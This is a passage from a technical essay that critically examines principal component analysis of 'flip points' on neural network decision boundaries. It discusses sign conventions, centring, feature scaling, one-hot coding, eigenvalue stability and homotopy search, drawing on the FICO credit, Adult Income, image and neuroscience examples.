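When the closest flip point meets the conditions given earlier, the flip vector dᵢ is parallel to the normal Nᵢ at that point. If rᵢ is the distance from the input to the boundary, the second-moment matrix of n flip vectors is

M = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² Nᵢ Nᵢᵀ,

where Σᵢ means a sum over the inputs. Lee and Landgrebe's estimate has the same form without the factor rᵢ².

| | Decision boundary feature matrix | Flip matrix |
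|---|---|---|
| Vector for each example | Unit normal | Normal multiplied by the distance to the boundary |
| Weight of each example | Equal | Squared distance, so twice as far counts four times as much |
| Point on the boundary | Where a line to an example of the other class crosses it | Closest flip point |
| Average subtracted first | No | Yes in standard principal component analysis |
| What the analyst takes from it | How many directions are needed, and a set of them | Main directions, and the features with the largest loadings |

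The weights change the components but not the space they span. For any direction v, the number vᵀMv is the average of rᵢ²(v·Nᵢ)². As long as every distance is positive, that average is zero only if v is perpendicular to all the normals, whatever the distances are. Two matrices built from the same boundary points, one with the weights and one without, therefore have the same rank and the same redundant directions. (Subtracting the average can lower the rank by one.)

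In the circle example from the first section, the first component gave all its weight to one feature because one input was further from the boundary than the other. Unit normals at the same two boundary points give each feature exactly half the weight. Both matrices have rank two, so either one gives the same count of directions that matter, but the feature ranking from the original vectors depends on how far the inputs are from the boundary.

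Squared distances also give the least weight to the inputs nearest the boundary, which a network often gets wrong. In the breast cancer data, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found an average distance to the boundary of 0.022 for the test mistakes and 0.103 for the correct classifications. In a combined matrix, an example at 0.103 would count about 22 times as much as one at 0.022. They avoid most of this problem by building separate matrices for mistakes and correct classifications.

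The redundancy theorem does not quite show that a feature is irrelevant if it never changes on the way to the closest flip points, because the theorem covers every point of the boundary and closest flip points may reach only part of it. In the earlier example of age and the bill, part of the boundary still faced in the direction of age after retraining, but the client's closest flip point was no longer on that part. A zero in the flip matrix is therefore weaker evidence that a feature doesn't matter than redundancy over the whole boundary would be.

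### Gradients instead of boundary normals

Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, applied the same algebra to gradients at the data points, which avoids finding the boundary. They take f, the logarithm of the probability that a network gives to some class, and average ∇f∇fᵀ over the data to form a matrix K. They then compute the eigenvectors of K, the first of which is the direction in which f is most sensitive to small changes, on average. They describe the method as principal component analysis without centring.

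The diagonal entries of K are the average squared sensitivities of f to each feature, and researchers had used them since the 1990s to decide which inputs a network could do without. A matrix of this kind therefore contains both a score for each feature and a set of joint directions, and the two can give the same feature different weights. In the cylinder simulation above, feature 1 accounts for about 75 percent of the squared loadings in the first component and feature 2 for about 25 percent. Adding up the squared loadings from all three components, weighted by their eigenvalues, recovers the diagonal. It gives the three features shares of about 53, 45 and 2 percent, which is much closer to the truth. However, the diagonal cannot show which features act together.

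Koyamada and colleagues tested their method on noisy images of digits drawn with straight edges. In this style, a 4 and a 9 differ only in the top edge. In the analysis of the network's score for "9", the third component was more useful than the first for telling the two digits apart, and it had especially large coefficients along the top edge. Ranking pixels by the first component would have understated the importance of that edge.

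They do not hold strictly to the cautious reading. They write that the size of a coefficient represents how sensitive f is to that feature, which is close to Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's claim. They also note that individual coefficients can be interpreted only if a feature means the same thing in every input. Handwritten digits vary in position and slant, so a given pixel may be part of a stroke in one image and background in the next. For these images, their maps showed little more than that the outer rim was unimportant.

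Brain scans aligned to a common template meet this condition better. In *Deep learning of fMRI big data*, Koyamada, Shikauchi and colleagues (2015) trained networks to identify which of seven kinds of task a person was doing from the activity of 116 brain regions. The best network was right for 50.7 percent of scans from people it had not seen in training, while linear classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common task. The linear classifiers therefore had no useful weights to interpret, which is the situation these methods are meant for. Koyamada and colleagues related the network's main directions to known patterns of connection between regions, so they were again interpreting combinations of features.

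Later papers using the same algebra make this distinction more explicit. *Model-Independent Detection of New Physics Signals Using Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Tests* (2021) describes how a classifier responds to each variable by the spread of that variable's entry in the gradient, and uses the eigenvectors only for relationships between variables. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) computes sensitive directions for one medical image at a time, and warns against treating them as a map of which anatomy is relevant.

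### Clusters of normals in the hippocampus

Principal components must be perpendicular to one another, even when the directions a boundary faces are not. Suppose half the normals are (1, 0) and the other half are (0.6, 0.8). The first component is (0.89, 0.45), with a share of 80 percent, and the second is (−0.45, 0.89). Neither is normal to the boundary anywhere. The components correctly describe the plane the normals span, but they don't show that the normals form two groups.

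Clustering the normals keeps such groups apart. Athanasiadis, Masserini and colleagues did this with recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, in *Low rate hippocampal delay period activity encodes behavioral experience* (2024). They trained a linear decoder to use the activity of a few neurons, in intervals of a tenth of a second, to tell whether a rat or gerbil had just turned left or right. They then pushed each recorded pattern across the decoder's boundary and back, leaving it close to the boundary. At each resulting point, they estimated the normal as the direction most nearly perpendicular to the differences between that point and its neighbors. They call the clusters of these normals "most informative directions".

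A linear decoder has a flat boundary with only one normal. Athanasiadis and colleagues could still find several clusters because they trained the decoder repeatedly on random halves of the data, which could produce boundaries facing different directions. In simulations with many neurons and heavily overlapping classes, the clusters came closer to the true direction than the decoder's weights did.

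The study also shows when a direction can reasonably be described by single features. Only about 20 percent of the active neurons seemed to contribute to the decoder's decisions, and in the example patterns usually just one neuron fired much more than normal. If nearly all of a direction's weight is on one feature, there is little practical difference between describing the direction and describing the feature. The result needs some caution because the decoder was weak. In control rats, it beat chance in only 4 of 18 sessions for one region of the hippocampus and 6 of 28 for another.

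### Shared directions in image classifiers

Image classifiers provided much of the early evidence that a large network's boundary has common directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found faint patterns that each changed a network's answer for most photographs they were added to. One pattern changed the VGG-F network's answer for 93.7 percent of 50,000 photographs. To explain this, they put the boundary normals near many images into a matrix and examined its singular values, which measure how strongly the normals line up with each of a set of perpendicular directions. The values fell quickly, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the normals.

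Going through the training images in a different order produced a different pattern, and five patterns made this way for one network were nearly perpendicular to one another. A network can therefore have many directions that each change most of its answers, and a method that returns only one of them misses the others.

In a follow-up, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), the same group linked these patterns to directions in which the boundary curves towards many images at once. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), Jetley, Lord and Torr asked whether networks also use such directions for ordinary classification. In one test, they used the DeepFool algorithm to find approximately the smallest change to each image that alters its classification, and stacked these changes in a matrix. The result was very nearly the flip matrix that Yousefzadeh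 and O'Leary proposed a year later.

Jetley and colleagues kept only the part of each image that lay along the leading directions of this matrix and ran the network on the result. Accuracy rose quickly when they added directions starting from the largest singular value, and slowly when they started from the smallest. This is a stronger test than Lee and Landgrebe's because the network stayed the same. The result shows that directions found from small changes near the boundary also carry much of the information that the network uses on unaltered images.

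The individual pixels were not very informative. One direction for the class "frog" looked like faint diamond-shaped stripes and nothing like a frog, yet adding it to a picture of a deer made the network answer "frog". Subtracting the same stripes also pushed images towards "frog", so even the sign of a pixel's coefficient had no fixed meaning for this direction. The pattern as a whole had a clear effect on the network.

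Later work has extended these findings from older networks. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports the same rapid fall in singular values for perturbations of handwritten digits. The fall was slower in a network trained to resist such perturbations, so the number of shared directions depends on training as well as on the data. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) explains mathematically why the leading eigenvectors of stacked unit gradients contain directions that change many predictions. Both results concern groups of directions, not the ranking of individual pixels.

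### Ships and airplanes

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also applied a flip matrix to images. They trained a network to separate ships from airplanes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using 2,304 wavelet coefficients per image, which describe patterns at different scales and positions. It correctly classified every training image and 84.2 percent of the test images. For the misclassified images, the flip matrix had rank 162 for flips from airplane to ship and 170 for flips from ship to airplane. They concluded that one could investigate the mistakes through a "very small subset of wavelet features".

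A flip matrix can have a low rank even when many features change. A matrix with a single row has rank one even if all 2,304 features change. In the matrix for misclassified ships, 53 percent of the entries were zero, so an average flip still changed nearly 1,100 features. If a matrix has rank 162, pivoted QR can pick out 162 columns whose linear combinations give all the others. But this makes the other features' changes predictable only for these particular images, and the network may still depend on those features.

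The rank may reflect only the number of mistakes. A matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of rows, and an accuracy of 84.2 percent on 2,000 test images means about 316 mistakes, or roughly 158 for each kind of flip if they were evenly divided. Ranks of 162 and 170 are about as high as that many rows allow. That would mean that almost every mistake added a new direction, so the mistakes would not share a small set of directions.

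The figures are not quite consistent, however. The two ranks add up to 332, which would need at least 332 mistakes, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not give the number of rows in either matrix. They also computed flip points for the roughly 10,000 training images but reported no rank for them. That rank would have been a better test, because with so many images a value far below 2,304 would have been informative.

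They plotted the first component for ships that the network had mistaken for airplanes, keeping only the pixels with coefficients above 0.05. That threshold is more than twice what each entry would be if a unit vector were spread evenly over 2,304 features. In many of the misclassified photographs, those pixels contained the ship's prow, which they suggest points to a weakness in the network that could be investigated further.

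That is a reasonable use of a component, and it relies on reading the component's pixels together, because a prow covers many pixels and no single pixel can identify it. It is harder to say whether the prow caused the mistakes. The same pixels may contain the prow in ships that the network classified correctly, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not check this. Covering the prow in the misclassified photographs and running the network again would have been a more direct test.

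## What the sign and size of a loading mean

Even an auditor who treats a component only as a joint direction of change has to read its loadings to find that direction. Loadings depend on the network and also on the analyst's choices, such as whether to measure age in years or decades and whether to subtract an average. Some of these choices can change which feature ranks first. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary describe features with large loadings as having a "positive impact" or a "negative impact" on a prediction, which makes the loadings sound like facts about the network alone.

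### Which way a component points

If Ma = λa, then M(−a) = λ(−a), so the negative of a component is also a solution with the same eigenvalue. Software returns one of the two more or less arbitrarily. Two programs can therefore both analyze the same flip matrix correctly and return opposite signs for every loading.

Two loadings with opposite signs still have opposite signs after the component is reversed. A component can therefore show that two features change in opposite directions along it, but calling one of them "positive" requires a convention.

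The analyst can fix the sign of a component a by taking flips of one kind only, such as "Bad" to "Good", averaging their vectors to get d̄, and choosing the sign that makes a·d̄ positive. A positive loading then means that the feature rises as inputs move along the component in the direction that leads, on average, to "Good". If a·d̄ is close to zero, the flip vectors point both ways along the component about equally, and the signs of its loadings mean little. Because the convention sets one sign for the whole component, a feature can still have a positive loading and a negative average change. Printing d̄ beside the loadings would reveal such cases.

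The convention fails when the vectors include both kinds of flip. In the linear example from the first section, g = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, the three flip vectors were (0.4, −0.2), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). Their average is (0.13, −0.07), so feature 1 gets a positive loading. Adding a fourth input at (4, 0), with flip vector (−2.8, 1.4), changes the average to (−0.6, 0.3). Feature 1's loading becomes negative, although the classifier and the component's line have not changed.

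The two opposite cones in the FICO plots create the same problem on a larger scale. A component fitted to both cones runs along their shared axis. Averaging the flip vectors from both cones leaves only the difference between them, so the sign would depend on which cone had more people or longer flip vectors. The analyst would have to use only one cone to give the sign a meaning.

Some features may tend to change in the same direction in both kinds of flip. In the credit-default network, O'Leary and Yousefzadeh found that gender rarely changed, but when it did, it went from female to male five times as often as from male to female. This was true of flips from "no default" to "default" and of the reverse, so it would be wrong to conclude that being male pushes this network towards one particular answer. An uneven number of men and women in the data may explain part of the imbalance, since only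 women can switch to male.

At least one published result mixes the two kinds of flip. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary analyzed all the misclassified training records for the 2020 income network together. Age had the largest coefficient in the first component, followed by weekly hours, and capital gains had the most significant negative coefficient. The mistakes presumably include people wrongly placed in each income class, so their flips go both ways. The signs show that age and capital gains tend to change in opposite directions along this component, but not which of these changes moves a person towards high income.

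### The delinquency loadings in the FICO data

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used only flips from "Bad" to "Good" in the FICO data, so the signs of the loadings could have a clear meaning. But they do not state a sign convention, and months since the last delinquency had a negative loading, which seemed odd. A tutorial for AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, reproduces part of FICO's data dictionary, including whether an increase or a decrease in each feature should lower the risk.

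| Feature | Change that should lower the risk | Loading for "Bad" to "Good" |
|---|---|---|
| Percent of accounts never delinquent | Increase | Positive |
| Worst delinquency on record | Increase | Negative |
| Months since last delinquency | Increase | Negative |
| Percent of accounts with a balance | No fixed direction | Positive |

"Worst delinquency", in the second row, is a code that rises as the record gets *better*, and a person who has never been delinquent has an 8. Its negative loading therefore means a move towards a worse record, so two of the three features with an expected direction move in the opposite direction.

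Reversing the sign of the whole component would correct the two delinquency features but make the percentage of accounts never delinquent wrong. No choice of sign makes all three agree with the dictionary, because features that should rise together have loadings of opposite sign.

The results for the first person in the file support the published orientation. At the closest flip point, that person's months since the last delinquency fell from 2 to 0.6. Several pairs of changes that also reached "Good" included raising the percentage of accounts never delinquent from 83 to 100. Both changes match the printed signs, though they come from one person out of thousands.

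Other flip points for the same person also change features in unexpected directions. One of the pairs lowers the external risk estimate, a summary score, from 55 to below 29.2, although a higher estimate should mean lower risk. When only the features measured in months could change, one route to "Good" reduced the age of the oldest account from 144 months to under 110 and raised the average account age to over 179. This is impossible for a real person, because the average age can't exceed the age of the oldest account. Some of the unexpected signs may come from parts of the boundary that no applicant could reach.

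FICO's special codes suggest a more specific explanation. The data use −9 for no record, −8 for no usable accounts or inquiries, and −7 for "condition not met". *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) compared repayment rates and concluded that a −7 for months since the last delinquency most likely means no delinquency in the past seven years. Some of the best records therefore have a value for this feature just below those of people who missed a payment this month.

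A network that treats these codes as ordinary numbers could learn that risk is low at −7, high around zero, and low again at around 80 months. For someone at 2 months, −7 is 9 units away and 84 months is 82 units away, so the smallest change that leads to a better classification may be a decrease. The first person's flip point is below their actual value, although it doesn't reach the codes.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary probably left the codes in. They list −8 as the first person's installment burden, treat every feature as continuous, and describe no replacement of special values. They also use all 10,459 records, whereas *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* excludes 588 in which every feature is −9. If they did leave the codes in, the negative loading probably has more to do with the coding than with missed payments.

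A simpler model of the same data supports this explanation. The tutorial for AI Explainability 360 treats the codes as missing values and fits a logistic regression using simple rules as inputs. In this regression, a delinquency within the last 21 months lowers the score for "Good", with a coefficient of −0.30. The regression's test accuracy is 72.6 percent, compared with 72.9 percent for the network, so a model can give delinquency the expected sign and still predict about as well.

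However, the codes don't explain everything. The value −7 appears in only two features, and worst delinquency is not one of them. The wrong direction can also appear among ordinary values. In *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), Chris Russell also found odd routes to "Good" with a different model. For a person whose last delinquency was 15 months ago, one route changed the value to −9, which looks like a coding problem, but another changed it to 7, an ordinary value that means a more recent delinquency.

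*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* replaces the code −7 in this feature with 84 months before training, so that people with clean records are at the safe end of the scale. *TIP* (2017) describes another option, splitting each feature into three columns, one for −7, one for −8 and one for ordinary values. Researchers could test the explanation directly by retraining the network with either change and checking whether the sign reverses.

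Constraining the flip points would also help. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, drew up twelve constraints for this data set after discussions with FICO staff, including that quantities cannot be negative and that percentages cannot exceed 100. They found that 4,383 of 5,000 altered applicants generated by LIME had negative quantities, so the problem also occurs with other methods. An analyst could impose such constraints in the optimization that finds the closest flip points, although a flip vector is then no longer parallel to the gradient wherever a constraint is active.

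### Centring can reverse the ranking

Subtracting the average flip vector before the analysis can completely change the ranking, as a very small network shows:

f(x) = x₁ + 0.2|x₂| − 2.

Two hidden units can compute |x₂|, which is the sum of the positive parts of x₂ and −x₂. The boundary is where f = 0. On either side of x₂ = 0, the score is five times as sensitive to feature 1 as to feature 2.

| Input | f | Closest flip point | Flip vector | After subtracting the average |
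|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.56, 2) | −1.04 | (1.56, 2.2) | (1, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) |
| (0.56, −2) | −1.04 | (1.56, −2.2) | (1, −0.2) | (0, −0.2) |
| (0.16, 4) | −1.04 | (1.16, 4.2) | (1, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) |
| (0.16, −4) | −1.04 | (1.16, −4.2) | (1, −0.2) | (0, −0.2) |

Without centring, the second-moment matrix has 1 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first component is (1, 0), with a share of 1/1.04, or 96 percent, so feature 1 ranks first. Centring subtracts the average flip vector, (1, 0), which removes every change in feature 1. The first component is then (0, 1), with a share of 100 percent, and feature 1 has a loading of zero.

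Both calculations are correct. The uncentred analysis finds the direction in which the flip vectors are longest overall, while the centred one finds the direction in which they vary most. Every input here needs the same increase in feature 1 to reach the boundary, so centring removes that feature's contribution. The centred ranking would therefore mislead an auditor who wants to know what drives the decisions.

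The general relation between the two matrices is

M = C + d̄d̄ᵀ,

where C is the covariance matrix and d̄ is the average flip vector. Centring removes the last term. If every flip vector were the same, C would be zero and the centred analysis would find no components at all, even though the network could hardly treat the inputs more consistently.

Centring matters most when all the flips are of one kind, because their average is then usually large. If the matrix contains two opposite cones of similar size, the average is small and subtracting it changes little, but the sign convention fails. An analyst who separates the two kinds of flip to get meaningful signs therefore has to be more careful about centring.

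Neither of the main papers states whether the analysis was centred. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary say only that they compute the principal components of the flip matrix. Elsewhere, they mention that the singular value decomposition identifies principal components, which would give uncentred components if the matrix was not centred first. But they computed some of their flip points with MATLAB, whose standard PCA function subtracts the average unless the user turns this off. Anyone reproducing the loadings can check for this step in the code that accompanies the 2020 paper.

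The FICO results also give indirect, inconclusive evidence that the vectors were centred before PCA. Pivoted QR normally begins with the column that has the largest uncentred sum of squares, and for flips from "Bad" to "Good" it ranked the average age of the accounts first. If those flip vectors formed a narrow cone, the matrix would be close to rank one, and the same feature should also have the largest loading in an uncentred first component. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not list it among the four most prominent features. Centring could explain this if the average age rose by a similar amount for most people, but the cone may also be wider than the plot suggests.

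The uncentred version is better for ranking features by influence, because its link to the gradient doesn't depend on how much the inputs have in common. The centred version is useful for finding groups of people whose vectors to the boundary point in different directions.

### Units

Distances between inputs require a scale for each feature, and the scale has a surprisingly large effect on a flip vector. One example is a linear score, g(x) = w·x + b, with every feature in its original unit. If the analyst measures feature j in units of size sⱼ, its new value is uⱼ = xⱼ/sⱼ. Measuring age in decades instead of years, for example, means sⱼ = 10.

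The score is the same function of the person as before, but the weight on uⱼ is now sⱼwⱼ. Since the closest flip point changes the features in proportion to their weights,

change in uⱼ = t sⱼwⱼ,

where t is the same number for every feature. Multiplying by sⱼ converts the change back to the original unit:

change in xⱼ = t sⱼ²wⱼ.

Suppose a network gives one year of age the same weight as one hour of work per week. With age in years, the closest flip point changes both features by the same number. Measuring age in decades leaves the network's decisions the same but makes the score ten times as sensitive to one unit of age. The closest flip point then changes age by ten times as many decades as it changes hours, so the loading on age is ten times the loading on hours. Converting decades back to years multiplies the change in age by ten again, which makes it 100 times the change in hours.

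A common solution is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. For a linear model, the loadings are then proportional to sⱼwⱼ, which is how much a typical difference between people in feature j changes the score. This is a reasonable definition of influence, but it depends on the population as well as the network. In a group of people of nearly the same age, age would rank low even if it had a large weight in the network.

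An analyst who wants to change the scale of the features can correct the loadings afterwards if the model is linear. If the boundary is curved, the analyst has to compute the flip points again, because the new scale can move the closest flip point to a different part of the boundary.

The breast cancer results may be an example of this problem. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary divided each standard error by the corresponding mean. They then rescaled the means and the "worst" measurements to run from 0 to 1, but do not mention doing this for the standard errors. A standard error is often a small fraction of its mean, so a change in this ratio that is large compared with the usual variation between patients could still add very little distance. The standard errors of radius and texture were the most prominent features for flips from benign to malignant, and they may matter to the network, but the scaling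 gave them an advantage.

### A change of race in the income data

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary describe one person in the Adult Income data in enough detail to work out how the scale affects a single flip vector. This person, number 53 in the training set, earns more than $50,000 a year. The closest flip point differs from this person's data in six features, and they conclude that race influences the network's decision and that this influence "should be questioned".

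This network's numerical features ran from 0 to 100, where 100 stood for an age of 100, 120 weekly hours, $200,000 in capital gains or $10,000 in capital losses. Switching from one category to another lowers the first category's value from 1 to 0 and raises the second's from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the squared distance.

| Change | On the network's scale | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gain, $0 to $625 | +0.31 | 0.10 |
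| Capital loss, $1,902 to $1,862 | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| Weekly hours, 60 to 59.8 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| Race, White to Asian or Pacific Islander | −1 and +1 | 2 |
| Employer, private to state government | −1 and +1 | 2 |
| Spouse, civilian to member of the armed forces | −1 and +1 | 2 |

The three category changes account for about 6 of the 6.3 units of squared distance. Changing age by ten years would have added 100 units. Race would therefore tend to appear in flip vectors even if the network were much more sensitive to a realistic difference in age.

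The flip point is still evidence that race has some effect. If race stayed the same and the other two categories changed as before, the numerical features would have to change by a distance of at least 1.5 on the network's scale (2.3 squared), compared with the actual 0.5. Otherwise, that flip point would have been closer than the one found. So if the solver really found the closest flip point, changing race does at least as much for this person as increasing the numerical changes from 0.5 to 1.5. This lower bound is weak, since a distance of 1.5 corresponds to a year and a half of age. The true effect could be much larger, and a constrained flip point with race held fixed would measure it.

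Education enters this network twice, as years of schooling and as a set of categories. One extra year adds 25 to the squared distance, because the upper bound for years is 20, while moving to a different education category adds only 2. The constraints that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary list do not link the two, so a flip point can apparently change the category to a master's degree without adding any years of schooling. A master's degree was one of the most prominent positive features in the network's first component. Education may well belong that high in the ranking, but the scale made it more likely to appear there as a category than as years of schooling.

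Scaling all the numerical features to run from 0 to 1 would have the opposite effect. Even moving age across its whole range would add only 1 unit of squared distance, half as much as changing race, so flip points would keep the original categories wherever possible. Both scales are common in machine learning, and neither reflects how a change of race compares with a change of age.

### Paired signs in categories

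One-hot coding, which gives each category its own column, also forces some loadings to be negative. Each flip vector either leaves a group of categories unchanged or has one −1 and one +1 in that group, so the group's entries add up to zero in every row of the flip matrix.

The loadings inherit this property. Let v have a 1 for each column in the group and 0 everywhere else, so that Fv = 0. For any component a with a nonzero eigenvalue,

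v·a = (1/λ) v·Ma = (1/nλ) (Fv)·(Fa) = 0.

The loadings in each group of categories must therefore add up to zero. Subtracting the average doesn't change this, because its entries in each group also add up to zero. If "master's degree" has a loading of 0.4, the loadings on the other education categories add up to −0.4, whatever the network has learned about them.

In 2019, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary reported that, for misclassified people, the largest coefficient in the first component was for the United States as native country, followed by being a wife and having capital gains. The most significant negative features were being a husband and having Cambodia or Ireland as native country. Much of this list is explained by the fact that "wife" and "husband" are alternatives within one group, and the three countries are alternatives within another. A flip point that changes someone's native country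 to the United States has to remove the original country. The negative loading on Cambodia may reflect only this, rather than anything the network has learned about Cambodians in particular.

The pairing also affects the sizes of loadings. Suppose everyone in a group moves into one education category, coming equally from 15 others. The destination's loading is 15 times as large as each of the others, although every flip involves one departure and one arrival. A ranking of columns would put the destination near the top and most of the others near the bottom. Adding up the squared loadings of all the education columns is a better way to compare education with age.

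Even a yes-or-no feature's loading depends on how the feature is coded. Changing gender adds 1 to the squared distance if gender is coded as one column and 2 if it is coded as two. The two-column coding also splits gender's loading into two loadings of equal size and opposite sign.

### Distant inputs and missing lengths

The flip matrix weights each input by its squared distance to the boundary, so a small minority of distant inputs can decide the ranking. Suppose 90 people reach the boundary by changing feature 1 by one unit, and ten reach it by changing feature 2 by four units. Averaged over all 100 people, the squared change is 0.9 for feature 1 and 1.6 for feature 2. Feature 2 ranks first with a share of 64 percent, although only ten people change it.

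This is a particular risk when an analyst examines mistakes. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest that misclassified training records far from the boundary can reveal errors in the data or poorly represented groups. Those records also have the most weight in a flip matrix of mistakes, so the features in its first component may reflect a few faulty records rather than the usual reasons for misclassification.

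The 588 empty FICO records could have a similar effect. If they stayed in the data, they would be 588 copies of the same input, all with the same closest flip point. If that point were three times as far away as a typical person's, each copy would count nine times as much, and together they would weigh about as much as 5,300 typical people. That is roughly half the number of real records, so the copies could dominate the component for one kind of flip.

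Dividing every flip vector by its length before the analysis gives each input the same weight. If this changes the ranking much, inputs far from their nearest decision flip partly determined the original ranking. Neither version is always better, since an auditor may have good reasons to care more about people who need a large change to get a different decision. Comparing the two takes little effort because the analyst already has the flip vectors.

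A component always has length one, so its loadings don't show how far a feature must change, although Yousefzadeh and O'Leary write that the analysis identifies the "directions and magnitudes of change" in each feature. Age could have a loading of 0.5 both in a group whose members need to be about a year older and in a group whose members need to be ten years older. Multiplying each loading by √λ restores the scale. In the linear example from the first section, the eigenvalue was 3.4 and the loading on feature 1 was 0.89, so the product is 0.89 × √3.4, or about 1.65, which is the root-mean-square change in feature 1 across the three flip vectors. When several components are important, the product gives only the part of the change along one of them.

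### Close eigenvalues

If two eigenvalues are equal, the loadings within the plane of their components are arbitrary, as they would be in the cylinder simulation with unlimited data. If the eigenvalues are close but not equal, the loadings are determined, but small random variations in the data can change them greatly.

The table shows how the first component of a second-moment matrix for two features depends on the average squared change in feature 2 and on a small off-diagonal entry. The average squared change in feature 1 is fixed at 1.

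| Average squared change in feature 2 | Off-diagonal entry | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | (1.00, 0.10) |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | (0.85, 0.53) |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | (0.85, −0.53) |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1.00 | −0.05 | (0.71, −0.71) |

When the features' average squared changes clearly differ, the small off-diagonal entry hardly affects the loadings. When they are nearly equal, the same entry gives feature 2 a large loading whose sign depends on the sign of the entry. Choosing a different sample of people could easily change an entry of this size. The sign convention doesn't remove this dependence, because it can only reverse all of a component's loadings together, which doesn't affect whether two of them have the same sign.

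Whether two eigenvalues are too close to separate depends on the number of flip vectors, n. For roughly normal data, the standard error of an eigenvalue is about √(2/n) times the eigenvalue. This is 11 percent for 158 flip vectors, roughly the number of test mistakes of each kind in the ship and airplane experiment, and 1.4 percent for 10,000. Two eigenvalues that differ by 10 percent might therefore be easy to separate in a full training set but impossible in a small group of mistakes.

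A bootstrap gives a more direct check without assuming a normal distribution. The analyst randomly draws n rows from the flip matrix with replacement and recomputes the first component. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range for every loading and shows how often each feature keeps its rank. Before comparing the results, the analyst must reverse any component that points away from the original, since arbitrary sign changes would otherwise make every loading look uncertain.

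If the first two components keep swapping order or rotating into each other, the analyst should report the plane they span rather than rank features by the first component alone. The sum of a feature's squared loadings on the two components stays the same however they rotate within that plane.

The bootstrap is fast because it reuses the same flip vectors, but this also means it can't detect solver errors or differences between networks trained from different starting points. Checking for those requires computing new flip points and training new networks, which takes much longer.

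### Reading a published component

These details determine what a reader can conclude from a list of features. The table compares the details a report should include with those the two main papers give for flips to the more favorable class.

| Information | Income network, 2019 | FICO network, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of flip | Yes | Yes |
| Number of flip vectors | No | No |
| Scale of each feature | Yes | No |
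| Coding of categories or special values | Categories only | No |
| Whether the analysis subtracts the average | No | No |
| Rule for choosing the sign | No | No |
| Loadings, eigenvalues and average flip vector | No | No |
| Weighting of distant inputs | No | No |
| Stability under resampling | No | No |

A reader can work out how the scale favors some features for the income network, but can't easily tell whether a feature ranks high for the FICO network because of the network, the scale or the special codes. Most of the missing information would fit into a sentence or a small table, and only the last row would have required much extra computation.

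## Whether the nearest flip is typical of how the model decides

A flip matrix contains only one boundary point for each input. The rest of the boundary does not affect the ranking, even though parts of it may lie almost as close in other directions. How well the ranking reflects the model's decisions therefore depends on whether the search finds the nearest point and whether that point is typical of the rest of the boundary.

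### Searching for the closest flip point

If the boundary is flat, finding the closest point on it is a convex problem, so a point that no small adjustment can improve is the closest one overall. A curved boundary can have several points that are each closer to the input than the boundary points around them. A solver that improves its answer in small steps may stop at any of these.

A neural network's score may hardly change across a large region and then change abruptly near the decision boundary. In the flat region the gradient is almost zero, so it gives the solver little information about which way to move.

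Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend a homotopy method, which solves an easier problem first and gradually turns it into the real one. Each neuron in their networks outputs erf(c/σ), where c is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant, and erf is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. A small σ makes the curve almost a step, and a large one makes it almost a straight line. Its slope is

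(2/(σ√π)) exp(−c²/σ²),

which cannot exceed 1 if σ is at least 2/√π, or about 1.13. The slope is practically zero when c is large compared with σ. The method works as follows.

1. Pass the input x through the network and adjust σ in each hidden layer, so that the slope of every neuron lies between a tiny positive number, such as 10⁻⁵, and 1.
2. Change the constants in the last layer as little as possible to make the two classes tie at x. The input is now a flip point of the altered network.
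3. Move σ and the constants part of the way back to their original values.
4. Find the flip point of this network that is closest to x, starting the search from the previous flip point.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the network has its original form.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary got their best results with one to ten rounds. A single round is an ordinary search starting at x.

The method gives each search a good starting point, but the search can still follow the wrong part of the boundary. Suppose a network has one feature and the input is 0. The score difference g is 1 at the input and falls steadily to the right, reaching zero at 1.5. To the left, g rises until −0.5 and then drops sharply to zero at −1, so the closest flip point is −1. Suppose the method first lowers g by 1 everywhere, so that the classes tie at the input, and then raises it back in five equal rounds.

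| Round | Flip point on the right | Flip point on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.78 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.93 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −1.00 |

The solver starts at 0 and follows the flip point on the right, which is closer at first. From the third round on, the one on the left is closer, but a solver that moves in small steps will not jump across to it. The solver therefore finds a change of +1.5 instead of −1, so the flip vector has the wrong sign and the wrong length. With one feature, an analyst could search in both directions, but with 20 or 100 features there are far too many directions to try.

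Yousefzadeh and O'Leary acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their search finds the closest flip point. In 2019, they trusted the search because some of the distances were very small and the distances proved useful. For example, they trained a network on only the 9,463 handwritten digits within 0.75 of a flip point, and it classified 97.9 percent of the test images correctly. Training on the same number of randomly chosen digits resulted in 96.2 percent accuracy on average, and training on the digits furthest from their flip points resulted in 90.6 percent. In 2020, they added that three software packages and their own homotopy algorithm almost always arrived at the same point.

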